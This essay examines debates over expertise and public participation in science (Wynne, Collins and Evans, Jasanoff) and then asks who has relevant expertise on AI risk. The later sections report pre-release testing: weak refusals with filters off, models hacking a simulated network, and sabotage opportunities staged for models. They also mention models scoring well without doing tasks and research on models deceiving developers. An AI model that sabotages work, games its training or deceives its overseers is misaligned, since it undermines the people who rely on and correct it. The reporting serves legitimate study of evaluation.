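GM crops give Wynne better evidence, because officials did eventually recognise that some objections were ethical. He says regulators treated the worry about "playing God" as a private matter, which shoppers could resolve by reading labels. Labels do help people avoid GM food, but they don't give anyone a say in whether a country should grow it. Wynne says regulators treated the complaint that institutions exaggerated their control over the consequences as a reason for scientists to do more risk assessment. They ignored the complaint that the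 crops brought little benefit, because they assumed that any product a company wanted to sell must be beneficial.

Wynne calls this way of imposing a frame dictatorial. In a footnote he compares the refusal to recognise citizens' concerns with the refusal of moral recognition in the Nazi camps, though he says the former is less deliberate, violent and total. The comparison is badly out of proportion, because opponents of GM crops could campaign, vote and refuse to buy the food, and they had a large effect on European policy.

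### Policy choices inside a risk assessment

Collins and Evans could accept most of this and assign it to the political phase. Wynne answers that technical and policy judgements shape each other, so separating them in advance leaves some policy choices inside what institutions present as "the science". When Antonsen and Nilsen interviewed him in 2013, he gave the example of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the European Union.

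The European Commission sets EFSA's terms of reference. If EFSA found no evidence that a GM crop was harmful, the Commission approved it, and European law obliged every member state to accept the decision. EFSA treated the Union as a single environment, although farming conditions in Finland differ from those around the Mediterranean, and Austria has many organic farms where GM pollen could contaminate the crops. Wynne thought this premise reflected the needs of the single market, in which a company should need one approval instead of 27. He supported European political unity, but objected to presenting a requirement of that unity as a scientific finding.

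EFSA also chose to compare the crops with ordinary intensive farming, so a crop that did no more damage than intensive farming could pass. The same crop might seem needlessly harmful compared with more ecological methods, even if everyone agreed on the measurements. EFSA could reasonably reply that a new crop will mostly replace intensively farmed ones, but that argument is about what European farming should be like as well as what it is like now.

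Scientists also have to make assumptions where evidence is lacking, such as when they use harm in laboratory rats to estimate harm in people. Wynne noted that the US National Research Council had recognised in 1983 that such choices were matters of policy. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers comparing how countries regulated pesticides and other products found that regulators reached different decisions from the same studies. Wynne attributed this to differences in which situations each country's committee considered relevant.

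The Commission later proposed letting member states refuse a crop that EFSA had approved, but only on non-scientific grounds. A government that believed its own soils, climate or farms created an extra danger could not have given that as its reason. Wynne and Fern Wickson criticised the proposal in 2012, and the European Parliament voted to amend it. In this dispute Wynne wanted more room for scientific argument. The Commission had treated a factual claim about local conditions as political. EFSA's choice of comparison was treated as scientific, although it was partly political.

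The EFSA case is good evidence that official labels can't be trusted to separate the two kinds of judgement, but it doesn't show that nobody can separate them. Wynne did so himself, and said that if he chaired an EFSA panel he would point out the policy choices in its work so that the Commission had to defend them in public. Collins and Evans want something close to this, but Wynne expects people to discover these choices by examining the assessment, often from outside the institution, whereas a division made beforehand depends on the institution noticing its own assumptions. Collins and Evans reasonably complained that his categories described cases very well but were hard to turn into a working institution.

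### The farmers and Sellafield

Collins and Evans saw the Cumbrian case as a meeting of two groups of experts. But in his original study, Wynne was at least as interested in the farmers' belief that some or all of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield plant, a question on which they had no special expertise.

Government scientists said they could rule this out. Radioactive caesium comes in two main forms, caesium-137 and caesium-134, and caesium-134 decays much faster. Measured by radioactivity, old material from Sellafield should therefore contain about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl should contain about twice as much. The scientists said the deposits on the fells had the Chernobyl "fingerprint".

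Many farmers privately disbelieved the officials. When the interviewers asked why, farmers often talked about the reactor fire of 1957 and the secrecy that followed. The interviewers did not at first see this as an answer. They then realised the farmers were explaining that they disbelieved the present claim because it came from the same kind of official who had misled them before.

The farmers had other reasons too. The farms that remained under restriction lay in a crescent close to Sellafield. Farmers asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl, and it referred them first to a document containing only later data and then to figures for the coastal lowlands. They concluded that officials either were hiding the measurements or had never taken any. One farmer saw 13 or 14 of his sheep fail a radiation test, and then the tester measured them again and got the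 number down to three. This made him wonder about the figures that officials stated with confidence.

Wynne did not think trust was the whole explanation, because whom the farmers trusted depended on whom they lived and worked with. He later described one farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield and also helped on the farm. Neighbours worked at the plant too, and it dominated the local economy. Blaming the plant for the caesium could weaken local support for it and damage relationships the farmer valued. But he also belonged to a network of farmers from further away, who blamed Sellafield and told Wynne so, though they were careful about what they said locally. The farmer knew he was torn between the two groups and talked about it openly in the interview.

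An opinion poll might have recorded him as a "don't know". Wynne argued that officials who mistake such silence for acceptance will later see protest as a sudden, irrational change of mind, when people may only have shifted slightly between loyalties they had always held. This convincingly explains why people kept their doubts private, but it is less convincing as a general explanation of the doubts themselves. The farmers had maps, failed predictions and unanswered requests for data, and a stranger with no ties to the valley might have become suspicious for the same reasons.

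### Durant's criticism and the charge of romanticism

Durant (2008), in *Accounting for expertise*, argued that researchers on the public understanding of science had replaced one gap between experts and the public with another. They no longer said the public lacked understanding, but they portrayed ordinary people as reflexive, meaning able to examine their own assumptions and position, and experts as unreflexive. Durant used Wynne's work as his main example and interpreted the difference portrayed there as one of kind, not degree.

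Wynne's study of Cumbria gives this reading some support. He wrote that the farmers thought about the limits of their own knowledge and their dependence on the experts, while the scientists showed no overt ability to reflect on their social position. Wynne replied that he had meant a difference in their situations. In a footnote, he had proposed that reflexivity is inversely proportional to power. The farmers had to think about the ministry because it could ruin them, whereas the ministry's scientists could do their jobs without thinking much about how they appeared to farmers. He expected to find far more self-criticism among research scientists, who work in many specialisms, move between them and compete fiercely.

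This answers the charge that he thinks experts are unreflexive by nature, and he had already suggested in his 1992 article that power might explain the difference. The article also mentions ecologists who later said they had known the contamination would last and had told the government. They said official advisers, who thought mainly in terms of physics, had ignored them. If they remembered correctly, some scientists did see the limits of the official model, and the advisory system failed to use what they knew. But the inverse law remains a proposal, and testing it would require comparing people with more and less power in several disputes.

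Other critics accused Wynne of romanticising lay knowledge. He had written that every democratic citizen may legitimately take part in disputes with expert institutions. The philosopher Martin Kusch, as Wynne reports him, took this to mean that every citizen is qualified to judge the health risks of GM crops or the likelihood of an explosion at a nuclear power station. Wynne replied that he meant every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is, which gives nobody a claim to specialist knowledge. He was irritated at having to say that scientists know more about technical questions within their training. He had never told experts that the public knows better than they do, only that it knows more than they think and knows some relevant things better than they do.

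On this reading, Wynne agrees with Collins and Evans about a great deal. Both sides accept that specialists judge specialist claims and that everyone may help choose the questions. Wynne is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because his talk of differences in people's whole way of being and knowing makes the agreement hard to see.

### Collins and Evans's rejoinder

Collins and Evans (2003) replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. According to Wynne, they dismissed the qualification he found in every citizen as mere "sociality", the ordinary human ability to live among other people. This is an opponent's paraphrase, but it fits their earlier argument about apprentices and banks, since an ability that everyone has cannot help decide who should judge a technical question.

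Wynne said he would not object to the word if people still had somewhere to use the ability. Once an institution has defined an issue as scientific, it dismisses citizens who say the issue is about something else, however good their judgement. Wynne is answering a different question from Collins and Evans. Sociality gives nobody a special claim to interpret a caesium reading, but because everyone has it, it is a good reason for letting everyone help frame the issue.

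Collins and Evans still disagree with Wynne about where the framing should happen. They would send public concerns to political institutions. Wynne objects that many of these concerns are about science itself, including who controls it, what its promoters promise, and how much scientific bodies exaggerate what they can predict. A parliament can debate exaggeration, but a scientific agency that overstates its certainty has to change its own practice. Wynne is right about such cases, and they give scientific bodies a reason to answer public criticism directly, though not to give the critics a vote on the findings.

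### When the public's claim is false

In Cumbria, officials later admitted that only about half the radioactive caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers who thought that some of it predated Chernobyl were right, and those who thought that none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. The scientists had been much too confident. Wynne's account of loyalties and past deceptions explains why the farmers suspected Sellafield, but it would explain their suspicion just as well if the plant had released nothing, so only measurements could show where the caesium came from.

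Wynne leaves technical questions to people with the relevant training, so his position does not require anyone to accept a false claim. It does imply that correcting a false claim may not end the dispute. One way to find out is to ask whether people would still object if they accepted the correction. Collins and Evans mention that Greenpeace blocked the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform and later had to admit that its scientific assessment was incorrect. That admission gave people who opposed the disposal because of the assessment a reason to reconsider, but not people who objected because they thought companies should never dump their waste at sea.

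Officials and sociologists can also be too quick to look for a deeper concern. A parent who refused the MMR vaccine only because they believed it caused autism was wrong about a fact. Telling that parent the dispute was really about trust would impose a meaning from outside, which is what Wynne accuses institutions of doing. The 1957 fire is different because the farmers brought it up themselves.

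Wynne says much less about cases in which a false belief produces the frame. Some parents may see vaccination as a conflict between their children's safety and the government's targets because they believe the vaccine causes autism. Once they learn that it does not, they have less reason to see it that way. People may frame an issue in many legitimate ways, but some frames depend on factual claims that specialists can show to be false.

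## Jasanoff's objection that expert authority is political

While Wynne asks what people mean when they reject expert advice, Jasanoff asks what entitles experts to their power over other people, a question that would remain even if everyone agreed on what the issue was. In the 1970s, for example, American regulators and chemical companies agreed that the issue was cancer. The regulators had to use experiments on animals, often at much higher doses, to estimate the danger to people. They assumed that no dose was safe, that risk fell in proportion to the dose, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animals. The companies called these assumptions scientifically untenable and the resulting rules needlessly expensive. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Jasanoff explained that the law required the agencies to prevent harm before it happened, so they felt they had to assume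 the worst. Under other assumptions, the people exposed would have borne the consequences of a mistake instead of the manufacturers.

Jasanoff first answered Collins and Evans in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) and developed her position over the next two decades. She argues that institutions with their own histories decide what counts as relevant expertise, and that experts who advise a government exercise public power and must answer for it. Collins and Evans would include farmers in a technical discussion because of what the farmers know. Jasanoff thinks a public hearing can also be worth holding because it makes officials explain themselves, even if nobody there improves the technical answer.

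### Experts as delegates

Jasanoff distinguishes a scientist who reports a finding from an expert who advises a government. Other specialists can check the finding. But governments often ask questions that fall within nobody's discipline, and they want answers before the evidence is complete, so they are asking for a judgement. Peer pressure may keep scientists honest about their data, but it doesn't show the public whether an adviser has drawn the line between safe and dangerous in the right place.

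Jasanoff therefore wants people to regard experts as delegates, an idea she introduced in *(No?) Accounting for Expertise* (2003). In her view, experts act on the public's behalf, under assumptions that the public can reopen, and they answer to the public as well as to their peers. This is compatible with Collins and Evans's point that nobody can delegate a skill, because the public hands over the authority to make a judgement, not the ability to make it.

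Collins and Evans could reply that experts only advise and that elected politicians answer for the decisions, but advice can settle a decision in practice, as EFSA's did on GM crops. Jasanoff has called American scientific advisers a "fifth branch" of government. The comparison with a delegate suits the regulators' assumptions about test animals better than it suits the measurements, because people can tell an ordinary delegate what to say, but a chemist who took instructions on what to find would be useless to them.

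### Who counts as an expert

Countries choose these delegates differently. According to Jasanoff, Americans judge experts mainly by their professional standing, and critics attack advisers for departing from pure science. British governments rely on people with a record of public service, whom they trust to see what the public needs. In Germany, laws often specify in detail who must sit on a committee, so that its members together cover every recognised point of view.

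Jasanoff finds a weakness in each arrangement. She thinks the BSE disaster showed the danger of Britain's faith in trusted individuals, because a small group can make honest mistakes about matters too complex for it. A German committee, once complete, leaves no room for a citizen whose view the law did not anticipate. In the United States, the language of pure science hides the judgements that experts make. These portraits are broad, and she notes that American law also requires balanced committees. But they suggest that knowledge alone doesn't determine who gets to advise a government. Levidow (2022) quotes a similar finding from Jasanoff's work on biotechnology, that national traditions "selectively delimited who spoke for people and issues".

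Jasanoff's account of how institutions recognise experts does not refute the view of Collins and colleagues that expertise is real, since the Cumbrian farmers understood hill sheep even while the ministry ignored them. But somebody has to decide who has expertise, and a body with official authority to do so, such as the Owls, would be one more institution influencing whom the government believes.

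A dispute over peer review shows how much can depend on who has that authority. In August 2003 the White House budget office proposed that outside specialists review the science behind major regulations, under the office's supervision. By one estimate, this would cover at least 200 draft documents a year. The proposal at first treated funding from regulatory agencies as a possible conflict of interest for scientists, but not funding from companies.

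Jasanoff, who normally stayed out of current controversies, urged the office to withdraw the plan. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. The office then dropped the one-sided rule and gave agencies more freedom. It also cited her research to support rigorous review but ignored her conclusion that science for regulation is political by nature. Besides checking the science, which hardly anyone would object to, the plan moved power from the agencies to the White House.

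### Technologies of humility

In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Jasanoff criticised governments for relying on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. These methods focus on what experts can measure, and their precision can make an incomplete analysis look complete. Toxicologists, for instance, had become very good at testing chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once.

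She wanted to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", meaning institutional habits for dealing with what experts cannot predict or control. Officials, experts and citizens would ask what a project is for (framing), who will be hurt (vulnerability), who benefits (distribution) and how anyone can know (learning).

One of her examples, the "Terminator" seed, shows what the questions can add. In 1998 Delta and Pine Land, a small cotton-seed company, patented a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year instead of replanting their own. The technique was still years from the market when rumours spread that the biotechnology company Monsanto would acquire the firm. The activist organisation Rural Advancement Foundation International named the technology after the science-fiction film and campaigned worldwide until Monsanto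 backed down.

Asking how each side frames the issue reveals a disagreement that no safety test would settle. The company wanted to protect its industry's intellectual property, while the campaigners asked whether a company should be able to stop farmers from saving seed. Vulnerability in this case depends on a farmer's income and choice of suppliers rather than on the physical traits that risk analysts usually measure. A question about distribution requires the company to say, preferably while the research is still under way, who would gain from the yearly seed sales and who would pay for them.

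People draw different lessons from the same events, which makes learning harder. Monsanto could conclude that it needed better publicity, while its critics could conclude that it needed to consult farmers earlier. Jasanoff thought that institutions tend to learn only what fits their original assumptions. After a gas leak at a US-designed chemical factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk. But it developed no new way to assess the danger of moving a technology to a country with very different industrial practices.

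The four questions cover what a narrow assessment would miss, but they provide no way to weigh the answers. Sterile seed might also help stop engineered crops from spreading, which some neighbouring farmers would welcome. Plant scientists would have to determine whether it does so reliably, but deciding whether that benefit justifies ending the reuse of seed is a political choice. Jasanoff described the force of her four topics as untested.

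She did not expect participation alone to solve the problem either. People may lack the knowledge or money to use a formal hearing, or may arrive after the main choices have been made. Openness can also make a conflict worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to a spending bill requiring public access to data from publicly funded research. He wanted the data behind a Harvard study that had helped justify strict limits on fine particles in the air. The law made researchers more accountable, but it also gave opponents of costly regulation a new way to attack the science. Jasanoff argued in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that science and participation often produce discord unless people also have trust and a sense of community.

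### The post-truth exchange

In 2017, Collins and colleagues linked STS to "post-truth" politics, arguing that by exposing the continuities between science and politics, the field had opened the way for right-wing populists as well as democrats. They argued that scholars who treat every challenge to experts as a failure to include someone have no answer to a politician who has public support. They also rejected Jasanoff's complaint, made the same year, that a focus on citizens' technical competence "misses the politics that frames the debate", saying that they had always made room for framing. This is true, but they had assigned framing to the political phase, whereas Jasanoff also finds politics in the work of expert bodies.

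In *No funeral bells* (2017), Jasanoff and her Harvard colleague Hilton Simmet objected that the term "post-truth" implies a past in which truth guided politics. American businesses had distrusted the expert agencies of the 1930s, and their pressure led to a 1946 law that let people challenge agencies' findings in court. From the late 1970s, industries accused regulators of bad science, and in the 2000s Democrats accused the Bush administration of rejecting science. Both sides claimed to defend science from politics, but they disagreed about what counted as science and what counted as politics.

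Jasanoff and Simmet argued that the facts governments use carry values in several ways. Somebody chooses which facts are worth finding, and the procedures for finding them reflect a society's views on who should be believed. Calling something a fact can also close a subject to debate, and facts help people imagine the future they want. A forecast of rising seas does not show what cutting emissions would mean for a low-paid worker in Michigan, but Jasanoff and Simmet thought many liberals had come to treat such questions as if science had answered them.

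Neither paper shows how scholars of science affected public trust. Collins and colleagues said their point held whether or not science studies had any causal influence. Jasanoff and Simmet cited a 2016 poll in which 85 per cent of British respondents wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions. That result counts against a general collapse of trust, although respondents may have disagreed about who the experts were.

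Jasanoff and Simmet explain well why better data seldom end a dispute over climate policy. Their account is less helpful when a claim is false. They say that the British and American governments short-circuited the democratic process when they claimed to have evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A more open process might have exposed the error, but the claim was false regardless of how it was debated.

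The same weakness affects Jasanoff and Simmet's comparison of Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, with the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Pruitt was reportedly dismissing scientists and repealing regulations in secret, while McKibben appealed to record heat and shrinking sea ice as "reality". Jasanoff and Simmet wrote that both men put what they considered self-evident ahead of wider agreement, though they added that Pruitt seemed blind to decades of research. McKibben may have paid too little attention to people who feared for their jobs, but anyone could check his figures.

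The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Jasanoff and Simmet valued openness and criticism in both science and democracy. Like Collins and Evans, they traced these values in science to Merton. In *The Essential Parallel Between Science and Democracy*, Jasanoff had argued that strengthening democratic values also renews the conditions for scientific discovery. But she warned that expertise often brings tunnel vision, so listening to the best-qualified scientists may not be enough to serve the public good.

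### Covid and "following the science"

In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022), Jasanoff compared the work of expert bodies with that of politicians. Experts decide how to represent a problem, combine conflicting views of it, and bridge the gap between what they know and what a government needs to know. She concluded that the people affected should have a say in how experts describe their situation. She also argued that a society trusts its experts only if they work in ways it already accepts, which she calls its civic epistemology.

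Jasanoff's main evidence came from the Covid pandemic. She wrote that French protesters against vaccine passes were largely expressing dissatisfaction with President Macron, and that the greatest political scandals in Britain were about officials who broke their own rules. In the United States, people fought over the science itself. She attributed this to the American habit of presenting restrictions as the direct result of science, so that people blamed science for unpopular decisions. She recommended admitting when a rule rests more on prudence and concern for others than on firm evidence.

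The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison does not show that the experts' language made masks a partisan issue in the United States. British ministers also said repeatedly in 2020 that they were following the science. The United States had bitterly divided parties and a president who contradicted his own health officials, and either could have had that effect whatever language the experts used.

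### Judging claims or judging experts

Weingart, a German sociologist, writes in *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* (2019) that "accountability" suggests experts are responsible to politicians and, beyond them, to the politicians' constituents. That could require lay people to judge technical claims, or only to appoint, question and dismiss the people who judge them. Jasanoff and Simmet proposed seven questions to ask about any public claim:

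- Who made it?
- Whose questions or purposes does it answer?
- On what authority does it rest?
- What is the evidence?
- Who can oversee or criticise it?
- What opening is there for opposing views?
- How will people settle disagreements?

Only the question about evidence clearly requires technical knowledge, but a member of the public can still ask it and let rival specialists examine the answer. The other questions mostly require what Collins and Evans call discrimination, which means judging the experts rather than the science.

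Accountability therefore requires more than choosing the experts, though it does not usually require lay people to judge technical claims. A citizen may be unable to tell whether a chemical caused tumours in rats. Once someone explains that regulators assumed people were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals, the same citizen can say whether that much caution is worth the cost. Appointing and dismissing regulators would not reveal that assumption, so the power to question them matters most.

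In a recent Harvard Magazine interview, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff said that people may be satisfied to let a close-knit group of scientists decide whether they have discovered a new particle. This is very close to what Collins and Evans said about gravitational waves. On infectious diseases, she said, people may ask for more lay involvement in making the knowledge. That could mean helping to choose what researchers study, which parents worried about the MMR vaccine could reasonably have done. But her case for accountability does not support having lay people help decide whether the vaccine causes autism.

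### When a government ignores the evidence

In a 2022 talk at Cambridge that Collins and colleagues quote, Jasanoff said expert institutions exercise authority that is political "in the very same way that our elected bodies are political". This goes too far. A parliament may ban a pesticide because voters dislike it, but a scientific committee that called the pesticide dangerous for that reason would be failing at its job. The comparison could also help a government treat unwelcome advice as just another party's opinion.

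Jasanoff does not accept that conclusion. She told The Harvard Crimson (2022) that studying how people construct knowledge does not mean denying reality or treating all opinions as equally good. She has long argued that governments need "serviceable truths", which must pass tests of scientific acceptability, support reasoned decisions, and assure people at risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests by waiting for certainty. A government that ignores good evidence fails the scientific part of this standard.

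Jasanoff's account of accountability gives another reason not to treat Pruitt's dismissal of scientists as democratic control over experts. An elected president had appointed him, but Jasanoff and Simmet objected that he showed no sign of answering to the public or to Congress. If experts must explain how they use public power, so must the officials who overrule them. *Returning from the Brink*, a reply to Jasanoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that appeals to contested facts are easy to dismiss as biased. It recommended reaffirming the norms of open decision-making and holding people accountable for breaking them.

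These norms help less when a government follows them and still ignores the evidence. Mbeki had his parliament's support for withholding antiretroviral drugs, and he could say he was giving dissenting scientists a hearing. In a 2009 essay reposted by AIDSTruth, Collins wrote that Mbeki was right in logic, because some scientists did doubt the drugs, but wrong for all practical purposes. Jasanoff and Simmet's questions about authority and evidence would have been the right ones to ask Mbeki, but the public would still have needed specialists to explain why the dissenters' answers were so poor.

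## Who has relevant expertise on AI risk

The researchers who had studied antiretroviral drugs were easy to identify, so Mbeki's critics could say whom he should have listened to. AI risk has no obvious group of specialists. The term covers a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, a model that helps someone build a weapon, mass unemployment, and a system that its developers can no longer control. A specialist in one of these may know little about the others. Anyone applying the third wave's test therefore has to ask what each group has learned to do and which claims about risk that skill helps its members judge.

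### People who build and test the models

The people who train frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, clearly have contributory expertise. They choose the training data and methods and see what happens when they change them. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. People who use it know from experience how a model can score well without doing the task properly. They can also see models before anyone has added safeguards, which few outsiders can do.

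Engineers do not learn how people will use a model by training it. An engineer may know exactly why a chatbot flatters its users but not know how a year of flattery affects a teenager.

Outside evaluators often have knowledge that a model's builders lack. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of whether OpenAI's newest model could help with biological misuse. The evaluators received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI their first findings four days later, and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. They tested the model with different safeguards switched on and off. Without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, an early version rarely refused requests in one of the misuse tests. After the evaluators reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards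 had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second line of defence, but outsiders with the right skill found it and got it changed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, does similar work on hacking. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models hacked a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. The evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and warned that the results do not show what the public versions will do. AISI has also tested three Anthropic models, one of them before release, by giving them simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage the work.

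Evaluators can judge whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it does so in a staged situation. They can't tell from these tests how many people will try to misuse the model, or how it will behave in situations they didn't think to stage. They also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving one model and delivering its final report.

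### Forecasters, social scientists and eminent outsiders

Forecasters specialise in estimating probabilities, and the best of them, known as superforecasters, have records of accuracy that anyone can check. No other group has such direct evidence of skill at prediction. But nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and success at predicting elections and wars may not carry over. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite research showing that specialists in a subject often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This may be because the specialists know something the forecasters don't, or because people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it.

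Social scientists have contributory expertise on structural risk. An economist who has studied how companies behave in a race to market can say whether voluntary restraint has lasted in other industries, and a political scientist may know how governments have verified arms agreements. Neither can say on that basis whether a particular method of controlling a model works. Sociologists of knowledge have a more unusual claim to expertise. Collins and Evans wrote in 2002 that Collins had already taken an active part in the controversy over AI, using his "knowledge about knowledge" to contribute to the debate instead of only describing it. On their principles, such knowledge qualifies a sociologist to discuss what it takes to understand something, but discussing how a model works inside also requires interactional expertise in computing.

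Eminent scientists from other fields are in the position of the physicists who signed the Oregon petition. A Nobel prize in chemistry gives its holder no special knowledge of AI. Some have referred expertise. For example, a person who has run a laboratory handling dangerous viruses knows how safety rules fail under pressure. Others have the right skill for one narrow question. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Number theorists can explain better than any AI engineer how hard such a proof is, and so how well the model reasons, but their knowledge of primes does not help them judge whether the model would obey its developers.

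### People with direct experience of harm

Data workers label and rate the text and images that companies use to train models, and some of them sort violent or abusive material. They know how long they have for each item and which instructions they cannot follow in that time. The farm workers had similar knowledge about spraying 2,4,5-T. A company may assume that its training data reflect careful human judgement, while the workers may know otherwise. Their experience does not show how a model trained on hurried ratings will behave. Finding that out requires experiments on the model.

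A teacher who has watched several classes use chatbots over a year will have seen things a researcher would not think to ask about, such as which pupils stop attempting a first draft. Teachers can therefore help decide what a study should measure. To find out whether chatbots make pupils learn less, researchers have to compare pupils who use them with similar pupils who don't, because one teacher cannot see how much the same class would have learned without them.

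Only a comparison of many users could establish that chatbots raise the suicide rate, so on that question families who have sued AI companies after a relative's death are in the same position as the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine. But these families often have the conversations, and anyone can read what a chatbot wrote to someone in despair, whereas a parent could not see what a vaccine did inside a child. A single transcript is enough to show that a safeguard failed at least once, and the family knows better than anyone what the person was like before. The transcript doesn't show whether the person would have died anyway. It also doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the company usually holds the records that would help researchers find out.

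### Several core-sets

AI risk as a whole has no small core-set like that of a dispute in physics. In 2024 Collins and colleagues suggested that a set of people forms a specialist group if an outsider would find it hard to pass as a member in an imitation game. Parents and people who calculate gravitational waveforms are such groups, but people with brown hair are not. By this test, researchers who study whether models deceive their developers are probably a specialist group, and so are those who test whether models can help with biological weapons. "AI risk experts" probably are not, because a specialist in deception and a specialist in the electricity use of data centres share few technical terms.

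AI risk has several small core-sets, and some dangers may have none because nobody has funded the research. Companies have strong reasons to fund research on making models follow instructions, but weaker reasons to fund research on how their products affect schools. Headlines about what "AI experts" believe usually give an average across specialists in different subjects.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues made one of the largest attempts to collect such beliefs. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

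To take part, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Nearly all had the job experience, and most had both. Participants then identified which of 24 types of risk they knew about, and rated the severity of only those. Restricting people to their specialisms fits the third wave's approach, but self-description is a weak way to do it. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

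For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage in areas such as democracy and privacy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21 per cent, then concentration of power at 18 per cent and competition between developers at 16.6 per cent. False information ranked fifth in overall severity, with a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

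The participants also considered a future in which governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In this scenario, the estimates fell to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7 per cent for competition between developers. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

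A financial loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died, so these figures shouldn't be read as predictions of mass death. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the harms already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that an "authoritarian lock-in" might be far worse than a million deaths, although they put both at the same level. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies.

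Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one of them counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also quote an estimate from that tournament of roughly 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. On questions closer to their own, they found that estimates from forecasting platforms were within a factor of ten of their panel's. A tenfold difference, such as between 2 and 20 per cent, would justify quite different policies.

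The experts still disagreed after three rounds. They differed most on the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks without precedent, such as misalignment. When they chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose it. Overdependence on AI ranked eighth among these worries but only twentieth in severity. The severity scale may not have measured something that mattered to the participants, or people may worry more about subjects they have not studied.

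They agreed more about who stood to suffer. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and thought the developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. The responsibility rating combined how far someone causes a harm, how able they are to prevent it, and how far they ought to. Experts may know more than others about cause and ability, but that knowledge does not settle who ought to act.

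The panel was also narrow. Of the 211 people whose region is known, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Only nine of the 227 whose employer is known worked for a frontier AI company. The researchers could track responses from the 826 people who were invited directly or referred personally, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, which may have attracted people who were already alarmed.

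The entry rules would have excluded a data worker, a teacher or a bereaved parent unless they also had a career in AI risk. That makes sense for estimating the danger from weapons, but less for judging how vulnerable schools are, because a teacher's experience is directly relevant there. By the third wave's standards, the study admitted self-described experts too easily and was too strict about requiring a suitable job or publications from everyone else.

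### How far safety researchers agree

Specialists within one field of AI safety disagree with each other, as a panel of people from many fields might. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in experimental safety research to score 135 research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests had missed. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

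Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A minister who asked two of these researchers which of two projects to fund could therefore expect conflicting advice nearly half the time.

Discussion alone did little to raise agreement, which was 49 per cent across all the judgements made afterwards. It reached 68 per cent only among the judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these at 77 per cent. They chose these pairs because they needed clear examples for a test of AI models, so the 77 per cent figure does not measure the general level of agreement in the field.

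Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work, both mistakes that a colleague can correct. But 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work on future models, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

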